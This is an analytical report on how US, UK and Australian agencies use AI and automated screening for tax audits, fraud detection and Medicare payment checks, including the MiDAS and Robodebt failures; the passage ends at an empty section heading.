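The IRS created its Large Partnership Compliance programme in 2021 to focus on the biggest cases. The table shows how returns for tax year 2021 moved through the programme.

| Stage | Returns |
|---|---|
| Partnerships with over $10 million in assets | 282,884 |
| Large enough for the programme | 1,617 |
| Sent to staff for review | 150 |
| Selected for audit | 82 |
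| Closed by December 2025 | 36 |
| Closed without any change | 33 |

The figure of 1,617 counts large partnerships, not suspicious returns. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the IRS first identified which partnerships were large and then used the model to assess the risk of each one. The IRS chose 150 of them from a range of industries, and staff picked 78 for audit. Related transactions brought in a few more partnerships, for a total of 82, with average assets of more than $10 billion. The programme therefore selected about 5% of the largest partnerships but only 0.03% of all those with over $10 million in assets.

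The IRS ran the model only once for that tax year, which left out 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. A second run would have needed little more than computing time. The IRS told TIGTA that it had too few people to review and audit more cases, and wanted staff to finish their risk assessments within 90 days to leave auditors enough time before the deadline.

The missing run probably made little difference to the number of audits. If the late returns resembled the rest, about 13 of them would have been large enough for the programme, and the IRS would have audited one at most. The more serious problem is that the gap is predictable. Many of the late returns would come from partnerships whose tax year doesn't end in December, and TIGTA warns that large partnerships could use this to avoid a layer of review. The IRS has agreed to run the selection several times a year, as it already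 does for large corporations.

### Does a 92% no-change rate mean the model failed?

The no-change rate, the share of closed audits that end without any adjustment to the return, was 92% (33 of the 36 closed cases). In the other three, the IRS either adjusted the return after an audit or closed the case without one. TIGTA redacted the number of each, so probably only one or two audits had found anything.

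The 92% no-change rate may overstate how often the model chose wrongly, because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner, as IRS managers told TIGTA in 2025. Suppose an agency starts 100 audits. Half of the returns are correct and take a year to check, while the other half contain errors that take three years to establish. After two years, the agency has closed 50 audits, all without change, so its no-change rate is 100%. After three years, it has closed all 100 and the rate is 50%.

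In the IRS programme, 43 audits were still in progress at the end of 2025, and three returns had no auditor two years after their selection. The final no-change rate would be about 40% if all 46 led to adjustments and 96% if none did. The rate for all partnership audits for tax year 2021 was 47%. To match it, only five or six of the 46 could close without change, which is possible if nearly all the correct returns closed first. The comparison is also loose, because the 47% includes small partnerships and will change as open audits close.

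A return may be wrong even if an audit leaves it unchanged. The auditor may have been unable to trace a transaction through the partnership's tiers, or the IRS may have dropped the case. *IRS staff cuts mean less scrutiny for ultra-wealthy, officials warn*, by Najmabadi, quotes a senior manager as saying in early 2025 that the agency had already closed some big-business cases amid layoffs. Nobody has linked those closures to the 82 partnerships, but they show why a no-change rate from 2025 is a poor test of a model.

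An audit programme can also have a high no-change rate and still bring in a lot of money. Ryan Hess and colleagues (2024), in *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures*, estimated that each dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships brings in $20, as TIGTA notes. They also found that the average adjustment was eight times the average in audits of large corporations. If each of the 82 audits cost $500,000, the total would be $41 million, and a return of $20 per dollar would be $820 million. A few very large adjustments could supply that even if every other audit found nothing. But the $20 is an average for past audits, and further audits could bring in less.

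### How the IRS trained and tested the model

The partnership model was unsupervised, meaning that the IRS trained it on current returns without the results of past audits. The model searched for returns that differed from the rest, for example because their expenses were unusually high. Tax experts also identified transactions they considered risky.

This method avoids copying earlier auditors' blind spots, but an unusual return is not necessarily wrong. A partnership building a pipeline may lawfully report huge expenses and almost no income for years. And if hundreds of partnerships use the same abusive deduction, it will look normal. The experts can correct for schemes they know about, but only audit results can show which unusual features lead to unpaid tax.

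In 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS did not always use audit results to improve its models and had no adequate way to check whether the models worked better than its older methods. The IRS had tested the partnership model before using it but had not run a pilot, so it has no group of similar partnerships, chosen by staff or at random, to compare with the 82 partnerships. It was reviewing a sample of returns that the model had rated as free of risk, which could reveal some of what the model misses.

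The IRS had more success using AI on individual tax returns. In a controlled trial, it compared a model that suggests which items on a return to audit with staff who did the same job by hand. After adopting the model, it moved 14 of those staff to auditing, which it estimates could produce about $26 million a year in extra assessments. In a pilot of a separate model that chooses which individual returns to audit, the audits brought in more money per hour, but a larger share ended with no change to the tax owed. The IRS had not decided whether to use that model.

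The IRS agreed to use audit results and monitor performance, if staffing allows. Partnership results will come slowly. At the end of 2025, the IRS was still waiting for most results for tax year 2021, and one or two adjustments are far too few to train a model to recognize a bad partnership return.

### The letters that led to no audits

While the IRS was using AI to choose some partnerships to audit, it tried a cheaper approach on others. A partnership's balance sheet at the end of one year should match the one at the start of the next, and the partnership must attach an explanation if they differ. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships with unexplained discrepancies and gave each one 30 days to explain or correct the discrepancy. It warned that a missing or inadequate answer could lead to an audit.

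The IRS accepted the answers of 138 partnerships, rejected those of 182 for reasons such as insufficient evidence, and received no answer from 163. The discrepancy therefore remained unresolved in 345 cases, or 71% of the total. In April 2024 the IRS decided not to audit any of them.

The IRS had planned for two auditors to review each answer at the same time. Because it was short of staff, the second started only after the first had finished, and TIGTA found that this greatly lengthened the process. By April 2024, a 2021 return filed in March 2022 had only 11 months left for an audit, less than the IRS's usual minimum for starting one. A return filed in September 2022 had 17 months left, so the IRS could still have opened some audits, but it wanted the staff for higher-priority work, including the AI programme.

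Better detection would not have made this campaign succeed. Finding a mismatch between two balance sheets takes simple arithmetic, and the partnerships' replies suggest that many of the discrepancies deserved a closer look. The replies don't show how much tax was unpaid, since a partnership can keep poor records and still report the right profit, and the IRS did no audits to find out. Partnerships that ignored the letter were not audited for doing so either, which may make the next letter less persuasive.

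### Losing auditors and AI specialists together

In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion in extra funding to last until 2031. The agency planned to use it to raise its audit rate for large partnerships from 0.1% for tax year 2019 to 1% for 2026. By February 2026 Congress had reduced the total to about $26 billion, cutting $41.8 billion from enforcement. The unit responsible for partnerships and similar entities had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than 200 during the year. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration notes that nearly half of those who left were revenue agents, who carry out complex audits.

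Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the staff losses, FedScoop reported in *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. The number of active uses of AI at the IRS grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

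The twelvefold rise exaggerates the growth, because the first list left out many existing projects. The IRS began 84 of the 126 projects between June 2022 and June 2025, so about 42 were older, which suggests growth closer to threefold. In June 2025, 77 of the 126 were still in development, and only 18 of the 43 projects for tax compliance and fraud detection were in operation.

The IRS also lost many of the people who build and maintain these systems. Its research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. A separate AI team in the technology office had lost half its staff by May 2025 and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. GAO found that the IRS had neither identified the AI skills it needed nor planned how to replace the ones it had lost. A hiring freeze kept it from recruiting data scientists. The staff losses may also put the partnership model at risk, because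 an outside contractor built it and the IRS took over its maintenance at the end of 2024.

AI and audit staff depend on each other, so each loss makes the other worse. An official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy one model for prioritising returns because it might have nobody to do the audits. Other officials said that fewer audits would leave less data for training and updating models, for example after a change in tax law.

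Audit staffing has continued to shrink. The IRS had 17,517 audit and collection staff in January, down from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024, according to an August 2026 TIGTA report summarised in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). The extra enforcement money ran out in December 2025, and the IRS expects to spend 29% less on enforcement in fiscal year 2026 than in 2025. TIGTA said in November that the agency's total headcount was in line with historical levels but that many experienced employees had left (Heckman, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, 2026).

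IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano says technology is helping the agency target audits more efficiently, according to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, but that doesn't show whether he is right, because money often arrives years after an audit begins. Treasury officials cite a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting debts the IRS already knows about, so the figure is a poor measure of its audits.

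### Which of these problems could AI relieve?

AI can't restore funding that Congress has withdrawn or lift a hiring freeze, but political decisions explain less of the decline in audits than the 2025 layoffs might suggest. The IRS started 6,709 audits of partnerships of all sizes in fiscal year 2023, 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025, according to Taxgirl. About 86% of that fall came in 2024, when audit and collection staff grew by 35%. TIGTA attributes the overall decline to factors including a reorganisation, staff transfers, delayed training and the later cuts. Managers also had some choice about priorities, since the IRS started 17% more audits of large corporations in 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

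Running its selection software sooner could give the IRS more time before the legal deadline, even if the software became no more accurate. The IRS chose its partnership cases in the last three months of 2023, at least a year after most of the returns had arrived. It runs its model for individual returns about six times a year, as new returns come in. If it had scored partnerships the same way and kept to its 90-day review, it could have selected a return filed in September 2022 by the end of 2022, giving auditors most of an extra year. Bureaucracy Times' *IRS Partnership Reviews Stalled as Audit Deadlines Approached* (2026) reports that the IRS's promised corrections run to September 2027. By then it will be nearly too late, under the 12-month rule, to open audits of returns for 2024.

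The model should improve if the IRS feeds audit results back into it and compares the model's choices with a random sample. That would reduce wasted work, but the agency would first have to complete more audits.

AI could also save auditors' time by linking the forms that partnerships send their partners, so that nobody has to trace each tier by hand, and by checking whether a partnership's letter explains a discrepancy. People would still have to question the partnership, decide whether a transaction was lawful and defend the result on appeal. Auditing 2.7% of the 2023 returns would take about 9,000 audits, at least 27 times as many as the IRS carried out. Even if AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, as in the earlier bottleneck example, the 5.26-fold gain would raise the audit rate only to about 0.5%, half the rate the IRS had planned for 2026.

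## Can automated fraud screening grow without accusing the innocent?

Agencies that pay benefits, grants and medical bills have an advantage over tax auditors, who look for money that somebody has failed to pay. The agencies can check a payment before they send it. Automated screening has grown cheaply where software only delays a payment or refuses one that breaks a clear rule. But when agencies also used it to automatically accuse people of fraud or demand money back, as in Michigan and Australia, they wronged tens or hundreds of thousands of people and took years to put things right.

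### Stopping a payment or recovering it

Under the older approach, which US officials call "pay and chase", an agency pays a claim and investigates later. It then has to find the recipient, prove the overpayment and often go to court, by which time the money may be gone. HM Treasury's *Government response to the final report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* estimates that the UK lost £10.9 billion of its pandemic spending to fraud and error and has recovered £1.8 billion, or about 17%.

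Medicare also recovers money slowly. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports on its *Crushing Fraud* dashboard that its fraud contractors identified $2.6 billion in overpayments in 2025. Its annual report of the same title puts collections from reviews after payment at $371 million. Some of that money probably relates to earlier years, so the two figures do not give an exact recovery rate. By August of fiscal year 2026, CMS had identified another $1.8 billion and collected $378 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Trump admin blocks over $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare lab payments*.

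Holding the payment shifts much of the work to the claimant. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 suspicious claims, 700 from invented companies and 300 from real ones. If it pays them all, its staff must find and pursue all 700 fakes. If it holds the money and asks for records, most of the invented companies will never answer, and staff can concentrate on the 300 or so that do. The agency also needs no court judgment to keep money it has not paid out. A surge in fake claims therefore adds much less work than it would if the agency paid first and investigated later.

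In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), CMS noticed the sudden rise in billing and suspended payments to the suppliers. CMS says the suspensions stopped over 99% of the money. Recovering $4 billion after payment would have been much harder, especially since, as GAO notes, organised groups often route such payments abroad.

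The saving in work depends on treating a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. Invented companies don't answer letters, but honest people may also fail to reply because they have moved house, are in hospital or don't understand the question. A medical supplier can usually survive a delayed payment, but a family waiting for unemployment benefit may not be able to pay the rent.

### Do Not Pay

The US Treasury makes most federal payments on behalf of other agencies. Its Do Not Pay system lets those agencies check the people and companies they are about to pay against lists of the dead, prisoners, debtors and barred contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026), a match does not automatically stop a payment. The paying agency has to decide whether the match is correct and whether it is a reason not to pay. A barred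 contractor, for example, may still be owed money under an existing contract.

The reported amounts have grown very fast. Treasury prevented or recovered $652.7 million in fiscal year 2023 and over $4 billion in 2024, according to Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024). U.S. Treasury's *Do Not Pay* reports $11.7 billion for fiscal year 2025, about 18 times the 2023 figure.

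The $11.7 billion covers money that Treasury helped agencies prevent, detect or recover, and it includes "potential" improper payments, some of which may turn out to be correct. The 18-fold increase therefore doesn't show an 18-fold improvement in stopping fraud. The Congressional Research Service also found that Treasury has changed its performance measures for Do Not Pay several times in recent years, which makes the system's effectiveness hard to track over time. In fiscal year 2020, under an earlier measure, the system identified 22,800 improper payments worth $43.5 million.

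Narrower figures are easier to interpret. In 2024 Treasury gained temporary access to the full federal list of deaths, which helped it prevent or recover $113.5 million that year at a cost of $4.6 million, according to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026). That is about $25 for each dollar spent. Between March 2025 and July 2026, Treasury's Do Not Pay system stopped more than 4,900 payments to dead people, worth $99 million, according to a Treasury announcement cited in the Cato Institute's *Treasury’s Do Not Pay System Prevents Nearly $100 Million in Payment Errors* (2026).

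Comparing names with a list of deaths hardly needs AI, but Treasury does use machine learning against cheque fraud, where it prevented and recovered over $1.9 billion in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Treasury official Renata Miskell in *Statement of Renata Miskell* (2026). She attributed the slow adoption of Do Not Pay mainly to legal and administrative barriers, along with a lack of engagement by agencies. In fiscal year 2024, only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps needed to use all of Do Not Pay's databases. Treasury and the White House budget office expected to bring in every programme by the end of September 2026.

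Wider use will not help much if the matches are poor. Of the 48 agencies that reported using Do Not Pay in fiscal year 2024, 15 told the budget office it was not effective for them. The Department of Defense found that most of its matches were false positives. In one typical error, a supplier's tax number matched a dead person's social security number. The department also judged nearly all the remaining payments proper, because the suppliers had done the work. A larger system with matches like these would mainly give the department more proper payments to check.

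### Medicare's leads and suspensions

Medicare pays more than a billion claims a year. CMS automatically refuses claims that break a stated rule, such as claims that are missing information or that bill for two services a provider may not bill together. In 2025, one set of these checks refused nearly 1.2 million items and services worth over $200 million. This kind of screening can grow with the number of claims, because a computer applies published rules and no one is accused of fraud.

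CMS's Fraud Prevention System, by contrast, gives each provider a risk score that contractors use to choose whom to investigate. The score is based on signs such as a sudden jump in billing, more than 24 hours of care in one day, or patients who live improbably far away. The contractors then interview patients, visit premises and read medical records. CMS officials told GAO that they have no authority to refuse an individual claim solely because of data analysis. But CMS can suspend payments to a provider while it investigates a credible allegation of fraud, and can later revoke the provider's right to bill Medicare.

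The software now contributes to more of this work. It was involved in about 40% of the contractors' cases in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. GAO had earlier found that it accounted for about 20% of investigations in 2015 and 2016. The two measures differ somewhat, and the newer one counts a case even if the software added little.

CMS estimates that these contractors' cases prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments over the three years. The table groups GAO's breakdown of that total by how CMS arrived at each amount.

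| How CMS arrived at the amount | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of what suspended or expelled providers would have received | $10,541 million | 89% |
| Overpayments recovered | $652 million | 5% |
| Estimate of what courts may order | $554 million | 5% |
| Claims refused before payment | $159 million | 1% |

A projection of savings depends on how long the provider would have gone on billing, which nobody can observe. Suppose CMS expels a supplier that was receiving $1 million a month in false claims. If the supplier would have kept billing for a year, the expulsion saved $12 million. If the owners planned to disappear after two months, it saved $2 million, and if they return under another name, it saved even less.

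Outside reviewers have only partly checked this work. The health department's inspector general certified the Fraud Prevention System's savings in the first three annual reports, and CMS later changed its method on the inspector general's advice. GAO found the recent data reliable enough to describe but did not independently confirm the estimates.

One scheme also accounts for much of the total. About $7 billion came from expulsions in 2024 that did not involve the Fraud Prevention System, most of them linked to the catheter suppliers. Between 2022 and 2024, estimated savings rose from $1.1 billion to $8.5 billion a year, while payment suspensions fell from 451 to 303. CMS imposed 537 suspensions in 2025, so the number can grow, but savings are a poor guide to how many cases investigators can handle.

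For fiscal year 2025, CMS reports $41.9 billion in Medicare savings, up 59% from the year before. This figure covers far more than fraud, and 68% of it is "cost avoidance", meaning payments that CMS says it would otherwise have made. No one knows whether CMS is catching a larger share of fraud because, according to GAO, there is no reliable estimate of total Medicare fraud.

### Britain's £480 million

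The UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority, which helps government departments find fraud, had a budget of £14 million in 2024–25. It reports over £480 million in "audited" benefits, 28.5% more than the year before. A minister told Parliament that the authority had kept £480 million from reaching fraudsters and credited AI and data-matching, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th October 2025* (2025).

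About £186 million of this came from recoveries on pandemic loans and other support schemes, according to Government Transformation's *AI tools drive £480m public services fraud crackdown*. Fraudsters had already received that money, so "prevented" is too strong a word for it. Auditors can confirm a recovery from bank records, but for prevented losses they can only test whether the assumptions behind the estimate are reasonable. Unusual events can also change the totals substantially. A wider set of departments prevented and recovered £914 million in 2023–24, but only £341 million without what the government called extraordinary events, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government report shows quadrupling of detected fraud and error in two years*.

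### How much fraud is left?

Even at face value, these sums are small beside the estimated losses. US agencies made at least $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, $24 billion more than the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies doled out $186B in improper payments last year, GAO says* (2026). Treasury's $11.7 billion equals about 6% of the $186 billion. Improper payments include honest mistakes. GAO has separately estimated, from 2018 to 2022 data, that fraud alone costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year.

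The UK government puts its losses to fraud and error at £55 billion to £81 billion a year, so £480 million is less than 1% of the total. Civil Service World's *Counter-fraud function delivers £7.5bn savings across public sector* gives a much larger figure for the whole public sector. Even if all £7.5 billion were saved in one year, it would equal only 9% to 14% of the losses.

These gaps pressure governments to automate more of the process, including accusations and demands for repayment, as Michigan and Australia did.

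### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched up to six years of records for conflicts between claimants' and employers' reports. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who earned the money in the first month and then lost the job seemed to have worked while claiming benefits.

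MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their claim ended. One question was whether they had deliberately given false information. If they did not answer within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud. They had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,500 could become a debt of $7,500 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

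The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and about 44,000 of them (70%) were false. The error rate was 85% for the 40,195 findings the software made alone and 44% for the 22,589 in which staff took some part.

The second error rate matters for any plan to solve the problem by adding a human reviewer. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a reviewer who saw the same misleading file, with no reply from the claimant, had little chance of noticing the mistake. Claimants were best able to explain the discrepancy, but they often did not know that anyone had asked them to.

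The agency stopped making findings by software alone in 2015, after a group of claimants sued in federal court. It finished its review in August 2017 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million. A court gave final approval to that settlement in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

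### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only an annual figure. The Robodebt scheme divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. His annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. While unemployed, he receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. At the averaged income he would be entitled to only A$50, so the scheme bills him A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

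The agency asked people to explain the difference, and used the average if they did not reply or could not produce old payslips. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. The agency gained much of that speed by expecting people to show what they had earned instead of finding out itself.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. An annual average could not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, so debts calculated only by averaging had no legal basis. The government refunded or cancelled these debts without recalculating each one, so nobody knows how many of those people owed money. In early 2017 the government had acknowledged that about a fifth of those who received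 a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they explained.

| | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A conflict in the records and no satisfactory reply meant fraud | Annual income divided by 26 counted as fortnightly income |
| People or cases | 62,784 fraud findings | About 433,000 people |
| Errors found | 85% of findings by software alone, 44% of those with staff | All debts that rested on averaging alone were unlawful |
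| Main period | October 2013 to August 2015 | September 2016 to November 2019, after a trial from 2015 |
| Latest settlement | Approved in 2024 | Agreed in 2025 |
| Cost of correction | About $21 million in refunds and $20 million in damages | A$1.76 billion in refunded or cancelled debts, plus A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation |

Robodebt also lost money. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that it had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Software let officials apply an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people before a court examined it, though the software did not cause that failure.

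The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and often demanded the whole benefit back because of a small paperwork mistake. One of the indicators in its risk model was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation has cost billions of euros.

### The lawful pace of enforcement

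Public authorities have to give people notice, reasons, a chance to reply and usually an appeal. Under US data-matching law, for example, an agency that wants to cut or stop someone's benefit because of a match must first verify the match independently, tell the person what it found and generally allow 30 days for a reply. The agency therefore cannot lawfully act on a match for weeks, even if the computer finds it in a second.

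The 30-day notice period delays each case but takes no staff time, however many cases there are. Verification and appeals do take staff time, which grows with the number of matches. An agency that doubles its screening will need about twice as many people to verify the results, unless the matches become more accurate.

The present US government has tried to speed up matching. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, an August 2025 memorandum from the budget office's director, Russell Vought, announced a four-year waiver of the formal agreements that agencies had needed before comparing their records. The memorandum keeps the duties to verify, notify and hear objections. It should therefore produce more matches, and probably more work for the staff who check them.

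A private firm usually has more freedom than a state. A card company can block a payment in a second and leave the customer to complain, and an unhappy customer can switch to a competitor. Someone claiming unemployment benefits can claim them from only one state. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on.

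The difference is smaller in some industries. GAO interviewed five private health insurers and found that, like Medicare, they use data analysis to choose whom to investigate, not to refuse claims immediately. Five firms are too few to represent the industry, but their practice suggests that insurers sometimes have business reasons for caution as well as a legal duty.

Caution about accusing providers can also let fraudulent claims get paid. Until December 2025, when CMS suspended a provider, it generally did not tell the insurers that cover patients' share of Medicare bills, partly out of concern for due process and the provider's privacy. As a result, private insurers may have paid tens of millions of dollars towards the catheter scheme. CMS now shares its list of suspended providers with these insurers, but they are not allowed to refuse a claim just because the provider is on it.

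### Would better models allow faster enforcement?

More accurate software would reduce the number of innocent people accused, but it would do less to speed up the authority's work. The table shows a hypothetical agency whose software finds 50,000 real frauds a year, along with some false ones. Staff spend half an hour verifying each match, which clears 80% of the innocent people. The other innocent people receive a notice, and 80% of them contest it. Each contested notice takes three hours of staff time. None of the fraudsters contest.

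| | Current model | Better model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Innocent people who don't reply and lose the payment | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Staff hours | 74,000 | 29,900 | 25,000 |
| Full-time staff | 41 | 17 | 14 |

The better model cuts the harm by a factor of ten and the work by a factor of about two and a half. Even a perfect model would cut the work only by a factor of three, because the law requires staff to verify correct matches too. If the number of payments doubled every year, the work would return to its original level in about 19 months. Legislators could waive verification for very reliable matches, but someone would have to keep checking a sample to confirm they were still reliable.

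A better model could not have rescued Robodebt either, because an annual total doesn't show when a person earned the money. Better data could have solved this problem, and Australia has since obtained it. Employers now report pay to the tax office each time they pay their staff. Since December 2020, the welfare agency has used those reports to fill in people's income for them to check, which also lets them correct a mistake before it becomes a debt.

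The more practical response is to automate only the steps that do little harm. Medicare already uses software to rank providers for investigation and to reject incomplete claims. CMS also sent warning letters to providers whose bills for certain wound treatments looked excessive, and such a letter does little harm to an honest provider. CMS reports that suspect claims fell substantially, but it had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

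In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the protection people are due depends on what they stand to lose, how likely a mistake is and what further safeguards would cost. An authority can therefore move faster when it asks for a document than when it stops someone's income. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by relaxing the general restriction on important decisions made entirely by computer, though people still have the right to know about such a decision, challenge it and have a person intervene.

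In 2025 a new CMS team of analysts, investigators and lawyers suspended over $1.8 billion in payments to 249 Medicare providers, and CMS later expelled 127 of them. The other 122 may be innocent, still under investigation, or guilty of something that CMS could not prove. CMS has not published a breakdown, so the 51% expulsion rate does not show how often the team suspended payments by mistake.

In the same year, the UK tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because border records suggested they had left the country for good. Many of them still lived in Britain, and some had come home by a route the records missed. The authority had dropped a check against employment records that would have shown a parent still at work in the UK. It apologised, restored the check and promised to give families a month to reply before stopping payments.

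## What happens when the audited side uses AI too?

A large insurer can respond to an agency's questions with its own software, coders and lawyers, while a fake medical supplier may disappear. For example, in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, insurers earn more when they find more diagnoses in patients' records, which software is good at searching. In May 2025 the government announced that it would check far more of those diagnoses, using advanced software and many more staff. By late November 2026 it had not published any findings from the new audits.

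### How a diagnosis becomes money

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a monthly amount for each member. Under risk adjustment, it pays more for members whose diagnoses predict expensive care. Without this adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them. Each member has a risk score, where 1.0 means average expected cost, and serious or chronic conditions raise it.

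Suppose the government pays $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1.0, and a heart condition adds 0.3 to the score. Reporting the condition brings the insurer another $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. If searching one member's records costs $50 and one search in ten finds such a diagnosis, each diagnosis found costs $500. An insurer with 100,000 members would spend $5 million on searches and receive an extra $36 million a year. These figures are invented, and real amounts differ by diagnosis and patient.

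This kind of search is called a chart review. The insurer or its contractor collects doctors' notes, test results and hospital letters, and looks for diagnoses that nobody has reported for payment. Software that reads text can search the records first. It might connect a prescription for a heart drug with an old scan and a remark about breathlessness, then show all three to a coder, who decides whether they support a diagnosis.

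Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* describes growing use of AI across the programme. It also describes allegations that several insurers and medical providers inflated risk scores through "one-way" reviews, which look for diagnoses to add. The same software could look for reported diagnoses that the notes don't support, but each one it found would cost the insurer money.

Many added diagnoses are correct, since a doctor may treat a condition for years without putting it on a bill. But a correct diagnosis can still lead to overpayment, because the government bases its rates on patients in traditional Medicare, which has no chart reviews. Suppose doctors there report a heart condition only in serious cases, which cost $3,600 more a year to treat. If a chart review finds a mild case that costs only $500 more, the insurer still receives the extra $3,600.

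### How much does the extra coding cost?

In 2022 one in six members had a chart review that raised the insurer's payment, according to an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, cited in Healthcare Dive. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that chart reviews led to $24 billion in overpayments in 2023, according to the same article. CMS (2025) quotes federal estimates of about $17 billion a year in overpayments from all causes, and a MedPAC estimate of up to $43 billion.

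MedPAC's figures depend on a disputed method of comparing spending in Medicare Advantage with spending in traditional Medicare. Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, reports that the commission's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its work to insurers. Such a comparison can also count the mild heart case above as an overpayment, although an auditor would find nothing wrong with the record.

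None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, and the problem is older than the current tools. GAO reported that Medicare paid these insurers about $160 billion in 2014, and that CMS estimated about 9.5% of that, or roughly $15 billion, was improper. AI lowers the cost of searching records, so insurers can profitably search ones that were not worth a person's time before.

### The 2025 audit plan

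CMS checks diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. It samples an insurer's members and asks for the medical records behind their diagnoses. Certified coders read the records, and a diagnosis the records don't support counts as an overpayment. The insurer then has 60 days to appeal, according to CMS's *RADV Questions and Answers*.

These audits had recovered very little. CMS last recovered a significant amount after auditing payments for 2007. Its audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5% to 8%, but the government intended to collect only about $12 million for the three years, according to MMIT's *KHN Report Underscores Looming Issue of Extrapolation, FFS Errors in RADV Audits*. Healthcare Dive reported that in early 2026 CMS still expected to recover money from those audits "soon".

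In May 2025 CMS announced a much larger programme and promised to finish the audits for payment years 2018 to 2024 by early 2026.

| | Before | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' plans audited per payment year | About 60 | About 550 |
| Members sampled per plan | 35 | 35 to 200 |
| Medical coders | 40 | About 2,000 |

The old sample was about 2,100 members a year. The new one would be 19,250 to 110,000, or 9 to 52 times as many, and the number of coders would grow 50-fold. The new coders could therefore handle the increase for a single payment year without faster software. But CMS wanted to finish seven payment years in less than a year, which would have required software to do much of the reading.

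Eight months later, in a January 2026 memo, CMS was still "plan[ning] to secure" AI to support its coders, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* (2026). Human coders would make every decision that could lead to a repayment. CMS (2026) also said in the memo it would give insurers five months to submit records, up from three, and start a new round of audits about every three months.

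| Payment year | Start of audit | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | November 2024 | Findings expected by the end of 2026 |
| 2019 | Summer 2025 | Findings expected by the end of 2026 |
| 2020 | March 2026 | No published findings |
| 2021 | May 2026 | No published findings |
| 2022 | Not yet started | None |
| 2023 and 2024 | By November 2026 | No published findings |

CMS (2026) gives the dates for 2020 and 2021, and Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) gives the latest position. AIS Health's *CMS Kicks Off Payment Year 2018 RADV Audits* (2024) reported that CMS had originally promised the 2018 findings for mid-2026.

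Payments for 2018 depend on care that patients received in 2017. An insurer that reported an unsupported diagnosis from 2017 was therefore paid for it within about a year, but the audit result will arrive about nine years after the care. Audits also cover a smaller share of members than insurers' chart reviews do. The largest planned audit sample, 110,000 members, is 0.7% of the 16 million people in the programme in 2014, and the programme has grown since. Chart reviews raised payments for about 17% of members in 2022.

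### Why a legal rule matters more than faster reading

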